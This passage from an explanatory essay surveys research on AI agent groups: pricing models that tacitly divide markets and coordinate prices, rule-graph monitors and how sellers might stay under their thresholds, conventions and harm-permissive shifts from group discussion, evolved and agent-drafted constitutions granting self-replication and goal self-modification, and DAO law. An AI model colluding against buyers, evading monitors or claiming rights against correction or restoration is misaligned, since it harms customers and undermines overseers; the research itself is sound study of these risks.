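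| Buyers' gain from both products | 2,689 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market gives the sellers 711 more between them and reduces the buyers' gain by 889. (The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.) The sellers gain less than the buyers lose, even though the cheaper producer now makes every unit.

The sellers still face a social dilemma. If Seller 2 breaks the arrangement by making 20 units of A, the price of A falls to 60. Seller 2 earns 200 more, Seller 1 loses 600, and the buyers gain 700. In a fishery, such defection hurts everyone else, but here it helps the buyers. If Seller 1 responds by competing permanently, Seller 2 loses 356 in every later round, so cheating is unprofitable if every round has at least a 36% chance of being followed by another.

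### Division without an agreement

Lin and colleagues tested six models, each against a copy of itself, for 50 rounds. The sellers could not exchange messages and did not know when the game would end. Each was told to maximise long-run profit and saw the last 15 rounds of market data and its own notes. In one run with GPT-4.1, each seller ended up with one product to itself, and the buyers' gain fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

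The models' notes suggest that a division can begin when one seller retreats from an unprofitable product, and last because each seller sees a reason to leave the other alone. One GPT-4.1 seller decided to leave a product whose price had fallen below its costs. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet seller noted that its rival had stopped making product A, which left it a monopoly at a price of 72.5. Another GPT-4.1 seller, which had product B almost to itself, wrote a reminder to watch for the rival's return or for "sudden retaliation".

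The prompt suggested that making little or none of a product might be justified when costs were high, which may have nudged the sellers towards specialising, but it did not mention collusion. Cost differences don't fully explain the specialisation, because GPT-4.1 sellers also divided the market when the two costs were 49 and 50. Lin and colleagues found that many of the models could divide markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

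Sellers that can talk to each other may collude more openly. The evaluation company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, competing in a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Whether anyone enforces the division

A cartel is a group of sellers that restrains competition to share the profits of a monopoly. It needs collective discipline, because each member can gain by cheating unless the others punish it. High prices alone do not show that this discipline exists. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests for discipline by copying a simulated market partway through, forcing one seller in the copy to cheat for a round, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two versions.

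Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. Some training runs used a rival that copied the model's last price, and others used a rival that often undercut it. When the main example agent from each kind of training played a copy of itself, both sellers earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the agents responded differently when Tran and Yu forced a 10% price cut. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored the cut, so cheating was profitable. The agent trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, which made cheating unprofitable, though this held in only four of nine training runs. Of nine pricing models that they prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut.

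A division of the market is effectively binding only if a seller would not profit from returning to a rival's product. Lin and colleagues infer that their sellers stayed away because they expected retaliation, but they did not test this by forcing a seller to return. The division was not normatively binding between the sellers, because they had promised each other nothing. On Gilbert's account, an agreement would have given each seller standing to rebuke a rival who broke it. It would not have given the buyers any reason to respect the division.

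### A written prohibition and a public graph of rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same market to compare three regimes:

- **No governance.** The sellers receive only their business instructions.
- **A written prohibition.** The prompt also forbids collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and warns that a regulator may be watching.
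- **A rule graph.** A published file lists the statuses a seller can have, what moves it from one status to another, and the penalties. Software enforces the file.

The rule graph turns public evidence into a sanction in five steps:

1. The market publishes each seller's output, market share and prices.
2. A program called the Oracle checks these figures against fixed thresholds. It looks for sellers that change output together, sellers whose outputs stay unusually similar, products dominated by one seller, and sellers that specialise in one product. If it finds a likely violation, it opens a case that names the rule and the evidence.
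3. The published policy uses the case and the seller's current status to select a change of status. The usual path runs from active to warning, then to fined, then to suspended.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the file allows this change. It then applies the penalty and records it in a log that nobody can edit.
5. Both sellers read a notice in their next prompt that gives their status, any penalties, and how to recover good standing.

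A fine takes 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A seller can reduce its penalties by behaving well for two rounds. In the worked example, dividing the market earns a seller an extra 356 a round, and a 35% fine on its profit of 1,800 would be 630. That fine removes the incentive if the seller expects to pay it at least 56% of the time, while a 100% fine removes it at a likelihood of 20%.

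The experiment used three models. In three pairs, both sellers ran the same model, and in three others they ran different models. There were 90 runs in each regime. The table gives the average "collusion tier", a score from 0 (no sign of division) to 4 (severe).

| Sellers | No governance | Written prohibition | Rule graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
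| Grok-4 Fast | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| All runs | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The rule graph lowered the average tier in all six configurations, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if neither regime were better. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more when given it.

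However, the tier measures how far the sellers specialise and dominate their products, not how much buyers lose. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that sellers in the earlier research often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both sellers do this with opposite products, the tier is 4, even though the price is 57.5, which is lower than under competition. If each seller instead makes 30 units of each product, the tier is 0, even though the price is 70 and buyers lose as much as under complete division. Each seller then earns 1,500, compared with 1,444 under competition. The Oracle might detect that the outputs were too similar, but the experiment's main measure would record a success.

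The sellers' profits also suggest that they exploited buyers less fully than the tiers imply. Without governance, the two sellers' combined profit averaged 79,829 per run, equal to 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. One of the published notices dates from round 25. If every run lasted at least that long, the sellers earned at most 11% more than they would have by competing, whereas dividing the market completely would have earned them 25% more. Their profits were 16% lower under the rule graph, but fines account for part of that drop.

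In other experiments, written prohibitions had mixed results. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to collude on prices even when their prompts told them not to. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini did respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion.

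*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a financial penalty, using DeepSeek-V3.1. It measured prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With a prompt that favoured high prices, the index was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.24 with a warning that the market was monitored, and 0.08 with a penalty that grew as overcharging continued. Each condition had only seven runs, but the order fits the result for the rule graph.

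### Bound or merely deterred

The written prohibition states much the same rule as the rule-graph regime, but without the fines. If the sellers had accepted the rule as a reason to compete, they should have divided the market less when they read it, but on average they hardly did. The notices in the rule-graph regime also told sellers to diversify and how to recover their standing, and this advice may have helped. Testing the notices without the fines would show how much.

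Garra's penalty worked even though nobody told the agents about it. They saw only their reduced profits, and their notes contain no clear sign that they recognised a regulator. Agents that don't know about a rule cannot accept it as a norm in Conte and colleagues' sense.

Under the rule graph, the Controller issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and sellers received at least one warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. "Deterred" is therefore slightly too strong, since the threat of punishment did not keep most pairs compliant from the start.

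An agent with a selfish motive can still have an obligation, just as a person who pays taxes only for fear of prosecution still owes them. Nobody in the simulation has standing to complain, because its buyers are a formula for demand. The fines reduce the sellers' profits but compensate nobody, whereas restitution in the simulated fishery put the fish back. In a real market the buyers could complain, though probably to the company that used the agent, and the company's liability would depend on the law.

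### What a market with two sellers can show

These experiments show that sellers can divide a market without talking or being told to, and that automatic penalties can reduce the division, but not how common or durable collusion would be elsewhere. Keppo and colleagues found that patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers set prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one reduced the markup from 22% to 10%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

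*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* defends using simplified markets because researchers cannot measure collusion in a real market without knowing the exact demand. It also argues that real markets make collusion easier, since they have features such as stable competitors and predictable seasons. That is a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but real markets also have new entrants, changing costs and customers who negotiate, all of which can make collusion harder. A simulation of two sellers with a fixed demand formula cannot show which influences are stronger.

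The experiments also didn't test the rule graph against sellers determined to evade it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that sellers might learn to stay just within its thresholds. Such sellers could try to find an arrangement like the 30-unit one, perhaps varying their output enough to avoid suspicion.

### Who should set the limits

One response is that collectives should be able to bind themselves only within rules set by outsiders. The sellers' case supports this, because everything that makes a group good at keeping its commitments also makes it better at exploiting its customers, and the sellers have no reason to correct this themselves. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* would require agents to pass behavioural tests before making market decisions. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026),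 a companion to the market experiment, would keep the rules outside the agents, so that regulators could inspect the rules without seeing any company's code.

Outsiders can also choose the wrong rule. When the sellers in the example compete, each makes 27 units that the other could have made for 10 less. This wastes a total of 533 a round. A rule against specialising would preserve that waste and punish the sellers who make 80 and 5 units, even though their buyers pay less. A penalty on high prices, like Garra's, targets the harm more directly, but a regulator would need to know the competitive price. Buyers and sellers should therefore both be able to challenge the measure.

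The opposing view is that a group living under outside rules has no meaningful autonomy. This fits the rule-graph regime well, since the sellers did not write the rules, could not amend them and had no way to appeal. But removing the rules did not make the sellers a self-governing group. They still could not talk, vote or agree on anything, so each could only decide for itself.

The objection is weaker as a general claim. The fishers and irrigators Ostrom studied governed themselves under national laws, and did better where the state recognised their right to do so. A ban on dividing markets would still let a group of sellers agree on safety standards, share the cost of a warehouse or decide how to settle disputes. Outside rules threaten a group's autonomy when they dictate decisions whose burdens fall on its own members, but the group has a much weaker claim to decide alone when those burdens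 fall on buyers who have no vote. A better test of whether autonomy survives outside limits would let the agents write and amend their own rules within those limits, as some groups of language models do when they draft constitutions.

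## Language-model groups that make their own norms

Language models can come to share rules without drafting a constitution. A rule can emerge from many small interactions that nobody coordinates, or a search program can find it by testing alternatives. The rule's origin helps determine whether a group that follows it is governing itself or carrying out its operator's instructions.

### Conventions that nobody planned

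*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a "naming game" to study unplanned rules. A program pairs 24 copies of one model at random, and both players in a pair choose a letter from the same list of ten. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five games and tries to maximise its own points. Its prompt mentions only a "Player 2", so it has no reason to think it belongs to a group.

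The whole group nevertheless settled on one letter with each of the four models tested. Llama 3 also did so in groups of 200, and with the full alphabet to choose from. The letter is a convention, like the stroke of Hume's two rowers. It is effectively binding, because an agent that departs from it loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. But the agents have not promised to use it, and an agent whose partner picks a different letter has no grounds for complaint.

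The groups also developed preferences that their members lacked. When the only letters were Q and M, none of the models showed a reliable preference in its first game. Yet groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups of Llama 2 did so in 36. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26, which could be chance. The bias appeared after a few games. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time.

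Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a settled convention holds. They made some agents always use the other letter and counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the less favoured letter | Needed to overturn the favoured letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
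| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any pressure. In an earlier experiment with people, the figure was about 25%. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three games instead of five and Flint Ashery and colleagues ran fewer trials with them.

The game's payoffs favor switching only if more than half of an agent's partners use the new letter. A minority can still succeed because each agent judges from a few recent games. If five of 24 agents are committed, an uncommitted agent will have met committed agents in at least three of its last five games about 7% of the time. If it then switches, other agents become more likely to see the new letter too.

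### How the size of a group changes its choices

Flint, Aiello and colleagues published a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, in the journal PNAS in August 2026. They used the same game with 11 word pairs, many of them socially loaded, such as "her" and "his". To make large groups practical to study, they measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 histories it could remember, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents.

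Groups sometimes strengthened a preference their members already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes formed one that the members lacked individually. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Individual agents running Phi-4, Qwen's QwQ, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had almost the same leanings between "her" and "his", but groups of Phi-4 and of QwQ settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and of Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

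In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can decide which word the group adopts. Luck matters less as the group grows, and beyond a certain size every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few large groups of Llama agents never agreed. A developer who tests one agent, or a pilot group of ten, could therefore see a different convention from the one that a thousand agents adopt.

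City St George's, the London university where Flint and Baronchelli work, describes this bias as a mismatch between individual and group preferences, not a departure from human values. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) looks at opinions instead of names. It reports that in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence held steady or grew with group size, while the agents' own leanings tended to have less influence.

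### What a group finds acceptable

Discussion can also change moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to harm one person to benefit others. Each model answered alone and after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

All six models rated direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, as more acceptable after discussing it in a group than alone, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Across the models, discussion raised the odds of a more permissive rating by about 80%. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch.

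Groups of people shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes them more sensitive to consequences. The models shifted for varied reasons. Some gave less weight to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. These groups changed their members' own answers, whereas no member of the tenure committee shared its verdict. A group of models might therefore adopt a harsher norm than any of them would have proposed alone. In a related result, Anthropic reported in 2026 that teams of agents found solutions that were less ethical but more effective.

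### Telling a norm from a habit

A convention becomes a norm when members of a group hold one another to it, and language models seem poor at distinguishing the two. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model join two others that discussed exam questions and followed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the small model broke the rule, the others answered only "No response." Learning the rule was useful because the others' reasoning would improve the small model's own answers.

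Newcomers that had only a record of past discussions mostly failed to follow the group's rule. They did better with an added component that inferred the rule and edited their messages, but the better they followed the rule, the more they also copied quirks that nobody enforced. They kept copying these quirks even when Wynn and colleagues penalised it. An agent like this can fit in with a group without identifying which breaches the others may object to.

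*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) recounts two incidents in 2026 in which groups of deployed agents adopted shared conventions without being told to. Nobody has shown that these groups had norms backed by enforcement.

### Rules found by search

An operator can search for good rules instead of leaving them to chance. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) did this for six agents on a six-by-six grid in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, presented at ICML. Two teams of three gather materials for separate building projects over 40 turns. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has contributed least, so at most two survive. An agent can therefore help itself by sabotaging a rival.

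A constitution in this experiment is a list of rules in ordinary language, ranked by priority, which every agent finds in its prompt. Kumar and colleagues scored each one by the formula

score = 0.5 × work completed + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict,

with a minimum of 0. Since only a third of the agents can survive, the maximum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

In the evolutionary search, a language model analysed how the agents behaved under one constitution and proposed changes. A program then tested the new version in two simulations and favoured versions that scored well. Three pools of ten constitutions evolved in parallel for 30 iterations, and every five iterations the best fifth of each pool moved to neighbouring pools.

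| Constitution | Score | Work completed | Conflict | Share of actions spent on communication and other social moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and look after yourself | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 55% |
| Found by search | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 1% |

The winning constitution has seven rules, the first of which is to deposit any needed material immediately. Others are to broadcast messages only about clusters of two or more resources and to avoid aggression unless attacked. Kumar and colleagues argue that specific rules make agents predictable, so they have less need to talk. Agents under the "helpful, harmless and honest" constitution often announced where they were while still carrying materials they could have deposited.

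Silence may be less valuable in other settings, because sending a message in this world takes a whole turn. Ostrom's participants and the fishers in GovSim had separate time to talk, and talking helped them.

The comparison also favours the search, which could learn from dozens of simulations. The general principles were not tuned to this world, and Claude had a full description of the game but only one attempt. A person with the same feedback might do as well as the search. Kumar and colleagues count a society as a failure if either team loses all its members, but the scoring formula has no term for this, so two survivors from the same team get the same score as one from each.

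### A constitution drafted in debate

In an experiment reported in *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), agents wrote a bill of rights themselves. Their brief was to write it for a nation of AI agents that had received a virtual world to live in. It had to include rights, protections for vulnerable groups, obligations, and "red lines that cannot be crossed". Humans could enter the world in only half the sessions.

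One language model played every character in a session. Five debaters represented different outlooks, such as a libertarian and a communitarian, and a neutral secretary kept the record. Half the sessions added an authoritarian character, the "Hegemon". Each session had five phases:

1. Each debater drafts three or four articles without seeing the others' work, and the secretary pools them without names.
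2. The debaters comment on the pool, and the secretary summarises where they agree and disagree.
3. Each debater makes a final argument.
4. The secretary writes the constitution.
5. The debaters vote for or against every clause.

Six families of models wrote 40 constitutions with a total of 627 clauses. Many clauses resemble human laws applied to AI models, such as a ban on discrimination based on architecture or a right to due process before termination.

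The most unusual clause would let an agent use at most 2% of its daily computing allowance to replicate itself. Any copying beyond routine maintenance would need approval from at least 70% of the agents designated as "resource-stewards".

The drafts were much more permissive about self-modification. Of 49 clauses on the subject, 41 made it a right, four restricted it and none banned it. One draft gave agents the right to "autonomously evolve their goals, values, and capabilities". No draft distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own objectives. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that the models treated self-modification as a kind of learning because that was the closest human idea.

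To judge how original the clauses were, Ricaud and Galushko used software to measure how similar each one was to passages in 187 national constitutions, three human-rights instruments and five texts on digital rights and AI. The software responds to vocabulary as well as ideas, so a familiar right in technical language can look new. Ricaud and Galushko then read the clauses on four topics closely. They concluded that the agents mostly recombined existing law and did not work out what the new situations would change. In their view, such assemblies can assist human lawmakers but cannot replace them.

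Of the clauses whose source could be traced, 36% came from the digital-rights expert and about 15% from each of the other regular debaters. The digital-rights expert's share was larger because its file came first in alphabetical order. The Hegemon, whose role was to oppose the clauses, had no detectable effect on the themes of the constitutions, and in two model families it voted for every clause.

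### Whose rules they are

The players of the naming game could settle on any letter, but they did not choose one as a group. None of them knew that the convention existed, so none could accept or reject it as a rule for the group. The evolved constitution is closer to an operator's instruction. Kumar and colleagues chose the goal, a program selected the rules, and the agents received those rules in their prompts without a vote or a right to refuse.

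The drafting assemblies come closest to self-legislation because the agents proposed, debated and voted on the text. Working from an operator's brief doesn't rule out self-legislation. The convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787 had instructions to revise the Articles of Confederation but replaced them. Ricaud and Galushko's agents also went beyond their brief in places, for example by adding clauses on privacy and transparency.

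But the delegates in 1787 represented states that would be bound by the result. The debaters were characters whose disagreements the operator had assigned, and each session ended with the vote. Even the vote had little force, because the constitutions that Ricaud and Galushko analysed are drafts the secretary wrote before it. The two researchers call the exercise a synthetic imitation of the power to found a legal order, because the models have no political agency or mandate.

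*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators instead of one of their own. The paper requires the agents to do most of the deciding themselves but allows some outside input. By that standard, a group could make its own rules within an operator's brief if its members had their own aims and their vote decided which rules applied to them.

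### What would make the text bind

The evolved rules changed what agents did even though there was no penalty for breaking them, whereas a written prohibition barely affected the simulated sellers. This may be because depositing materials at once helps the team and also protects the agent from the Overseer, while a seller that obeys a ban on dividing the market may give up profit.

The rule against aggression is a harder test, because an agent could save itself by harming a rival. Agents under the evolved constitution never attacked anyone, and neither did those told to be harmless. However, every group in the comparison had a constitution, so the models might have been peaceful without one. Running the same world without the rule against aggression would show how much that rule contributed.

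Nobody has tested whether agents would obey one of the drafted constitutions, and many clauses would be difficult to apply even if agents tried to follow them. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent, only 18 specify who may do it. Another 27 require due process or some form of adjudication without naming an adjudicator, so an agent facing deletion could cite its right but would have nobody to appeal to. Most of the 86 also provide no remedy.

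To bind its members normatively, the group would need to adopt the text by a vote that decides whether it takes effect, appoint someone to hear complaints, and provide a remedy for breaches. To bind them effectively, it would also need a way to detect breaches and keep members from gaining by them. A good trial would have agents write a rule, operate under it, and then face a situation in which they would gain by breaking it. If the others objected to a breach by citing the rule they had adopted, that would be better evidence of a norm than obedience alone.

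### Changing rules and protecting them from change

A group that makes rules also needs a way to correct them. Conventions have no amendment procedure, so they can be too easy or too hard to change. In a group of 24, changing a rule by majority vote takes 13 members. Five Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents that always used a new letter could overturn the convention the other 19 were following. With Llama 2, it took 16 such agents to replace the favoured letter, so a majority of 13 would have failed. A vote avoids both problems if everyone hears the result and follows it.

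The evolved constitution changed many times, but only between simulations. Agents that found a rule harmful could not amend it. Kumar and colleagues leave later changes to the people who run the system. Rehm's fishers had more power over their own rules because they could pass new laws every round.

Some rules deserve protection from a temporary majority. A group can entrench these rules by making them harder to change than others, for example by requiring a larger majority. The more firmly a group entrenches a rule, the longer it may take to correct a mistake in it, so it makes sense to entrench only the rules whose loss would be hard to reverse.

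Agents that can copy themselves complicate this. Suppose ten agents must approve a change by 70%, and only four want it. If those four made ten voting copies, they would have 14 of 20 votes, which is 70%. The clause on copying would prevent this if someone enforced it, because the four would first need 70% approval to make the copies. A group with a voting threshold therefore also has to entrench a rule about who counts as a voter.

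An agent that rewrites its own goals may stop caring about a rule it helped to pass. On Gilbert's account, it would still owe the others compliance. But if only its former goals had made it comply, the commitment would no longer be effectively binding.

Operators can also restore an agent to an earlier version. If an agent votes for a rule on Tuesday and its operator restores Monday's version on Wednesday, the restored agent has no memory of the vote. Rules about consent to modification appear in 35 of the 40 drafts, and some require an agent's consent before anyone restores an earlier version. None covers whether consent given before such a change still binds the agent that exists afterwards. A public record of the vote would survive the change, but the group would still have to decide whether the vote binds the restored version.

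None of these protections works against an operator who can edit every agent's prompt. The group can entrench a rule against change by its own members, but only the operator can give up the power to override it. Operators have good reasons to keep some of that power. Discussion made the models in Keshmirian and colleagues' experiment more willing to harm individuals, and only 13 of the 40 drafted constitutions had any provisions about humans. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that whoever convenes such an assembly must write human accountability into its brief.

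## Organisations run by smart contracts and their standing in law

A group could try to prevent any single operator from rewriting its rules by putting them on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Someone who controls only a few of those computers cannot change the record. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. Despite its name, it isn't necessarily a legal contract.

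A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, uses smart contracts to run a common fund. Its members usually hold tokens that carry votes, and when they vote for a payment, the contracts can make it without a treasurer. "Autonomous" here means only that the software runs without a manager. Most members are people or companies, although an artificial agent could hold tokens too.

### The DAO and the fork

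In April 2016 the German company Slock.it launched an organisation called The DAO on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. It was meant to work as an investment fund without fund managers. People who sent in ether received tokens and would later vote on which projects to finance. Within a month they had sent about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million.

A member who disagreed with the others could "split", which meant taking her share of the money into a new child organisation. On 17 June somebody used this feature to take about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund:

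1. The attacker asked to split, and the program moved the attacker's share to a child organisation.
2. Before reducing the attacker's recorded balance, the program made a payment to the attacker's address, where the attacker had placed another program.
3. That program immediately asked for the split again. The recorded balance had not changed, so The DAO moved the same share a second time, and then a third.

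Someone entitled to 100 ether can take 3,000 by repeating this 30 times. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach.

The code stopped the attacker from moving the money out of the child organisation for 27 days. The DAO's members could not recover it in that time because they had no way to change the program. Ethereum's developers instead wrote a new version of the software that ran the whole blockchain. On 20 July most of the network switched to this version, which moved The DAO's ether to a program that paid token holders 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Such a change is called a "hard fork" because computers running the old and new versions no longer agree on the record. A minority kept the old version, in which the attacker still had the money, and it survives as Ethereum Classic.

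### Whether the fork broke the commitment

Under the terms on The DAO's website, its code set the conditions of membership, and no other description could add to them. Opponents of the fork took this literally and argued that the attacker had made a withdrawal the code allowed, and that members who had accepted the code had no grounds for complaint. They also worried about later agreements. People use smart contracts so that nobody can set an agreement aside when it becomes inconvenient, and the fork showed that enough people acting together could do so. Some of the fork's supporters had money in The DAO.

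Supporters of the fork replied that the members had agreed to finance projects together and to let dissenters leave with their own money, but not with everyone else's. They saw the fork as a correction like the one a court can make when two parties write down a price of $100 but both meant $1,000. The fork also left everyone free to keep running the old version.

The two sides were partly arguing about different commitments. The DAO's members had agreed with one another on how to use the fund, while many Ethereum users understood that nobody would rewrite the record. The fork upheld the agreement about the fund, at least by returning the members' money, but it probably broke the understanding about the record. On Gilbert's account, a majority cannot rescind a joint commitment for everyone unless the parties have agreed to majority rule, and Ethereum's users had not. An informal online vote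 favoured the fork, but the holders of most ether did not take part.

The DAO's program bound its members so tightly that they could not correct a mistake in it. They got their money back only because a larger group could override the program and chose to do so.

### The case against Ooki DAO

In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities and that automating an organisation did not exempt it from the law, but it brought no case. When another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued Ooki DAO in September 2022, a court had to decide whether such an organisation could be a defendant.

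A company called bZeroX ran a trading program that let users bet on the prices of virtual currencies with borrowed money. Whoever held the program's "Administrator Keys" could change its code, suspend trading and direct users' funds. In August 2021 bZeroX's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred the keys to Ooki DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use them. The CFTC alleged that the business had failed to register and to check its customers' identities, and that the founders had chosen a DAO to escape regulation.

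A lawsuit normally begins when someone delivers the papers to the defendant, but Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC posted the papers in the help chat and discussion forum on the DAO's website. It later also served the two founders. Four outside groups objected that a DAO is a technology, so suing one was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the comparison in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), because the token holders controlled the program through the keys just as the company had.

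California law defines an unincorporated association as two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. The group must also act under a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires the law to recognise it. Orrick found that the CFTC had sufficiently alleged each element. The token holders' common purpose was to govern the DAO, and fairness required recognition because the program was allegedly operating illegally and "someone must be responsible".

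He took a broad view of membership. A holder who voted against a decision was still a member, and one who never voted seemed to be a member too. It did not matter that tokens changed hands, because the CFTC was suing the organisation as the group of people who held them during a particular period. Holders who did not want to help govern could have sold their tokens or given them away. Hume rejected a similar argument about citizens who stay in their country. The argument is more convincing here because a token is much easier to give up than a country, but a buyer might still deny having agreed to share the organisation's debts.

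Ooki DAO lost by default because nobody appeared in court for it. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), Judge Orrick held that the organisation was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, which defines the term to include associations. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and prohibited further violations. He also ordered the website removed, which he thought might be the only way to give the prohibition any effect.

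The CFTC (2023) called the decision precedent-setting. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* is more cautious, because a default judgment has limited value as precedent. Orrick had to accept the CFTC's properly stated allegations as true, and no token holder had argued the other side. An organisation that counts as a "person" who can violate one statute also doesn't gain all the rights of a company.

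### What token holders risk

The judgment was against the organisation and did not order individual token holders to pay. But in a separate administrative order, the CFTC found the founders liable for the organisation's debts from its violations because they were members. In The National Law Review's *CFTC Ooki DAO Enforcement Action Update*, lawyers read the CFTC's case as implying that anyone who took part in governance could be personally liable. The investment firm Haun Ventures asked the CFTC for a rule limiting that liability.

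The risk is greatest if a court treats a DAO as a partnership. The National Law Review explains that the members would then be jointly and severally liable, so a creditor could collect the entire debt from any one of them. A member with 0.1% of the tokens would owe about $644 of the Ooki penalty if members shared it in proportion to their tokens, but might have to pay all $643,542 and then try to recover the rest from the other, anonymous members. In March 2023 another federal court in California let users who had lost money in a theft proceed with a claim that the same organisation was a partnership.

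This may explain why nobody defended Ooki DAO, since anyone who did could have become easy to pursue for its debts. Token holders had acted together before, when they voted to compensate users for an earlier theft, but no member had a duty to answer for the organisation in court.

Several US states have tried to solve this by giving DAOs a legal form. In 2018 Vermont created a "blockchain-based limited liability company", which must have a procedure for responding to security breaches. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law letting DAOs register as limited liability companies, so members normally risk only what they put in. The original law allowed an algorithm to manage the organisation only if its smart contracts could be updated, a condition The DAO would not have met. Since 2024, Wyoming has also offered a legal form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members, which can own property, sue and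 be sued in their own names.

Limited liability protects members but could encourage them to leave debts unpaid. Under a model law that the research group COALA published in 2021, if a DAO refuses to pay a judgment, the members who voted against paying become liable in proportion to their voting rights. Utah drew on this model for its DAO law in 2023. The rule leaves members free to decide together but holds them individually responsible for a decision to break the group's commitment. It works only if the members have money and a court can find them.

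### When an artificial agent could answer for itself

If a court cannot collect from Ooki DAO, it can look for the people behind the tokens. A group whose members are all artificial agents has no such people among its members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) asks when an artificial system could be responsible itself. He requires three things:

- Moral agency: it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong, and respond to those judgments.
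- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it can choose between its options.

List thinks some companies already meet these conditions, since they have procedures for judging what they may do and can respond to criticism with reasons. Being electronic or designed by humans would not in principle prevent a machine from meeting them too. The two DAOs show that a group may be able to deliberate but still lack control. The DAO's members could discuss the theft but could not change the code that permitted it, whereas Ooki DAO's members could have suspended trading.

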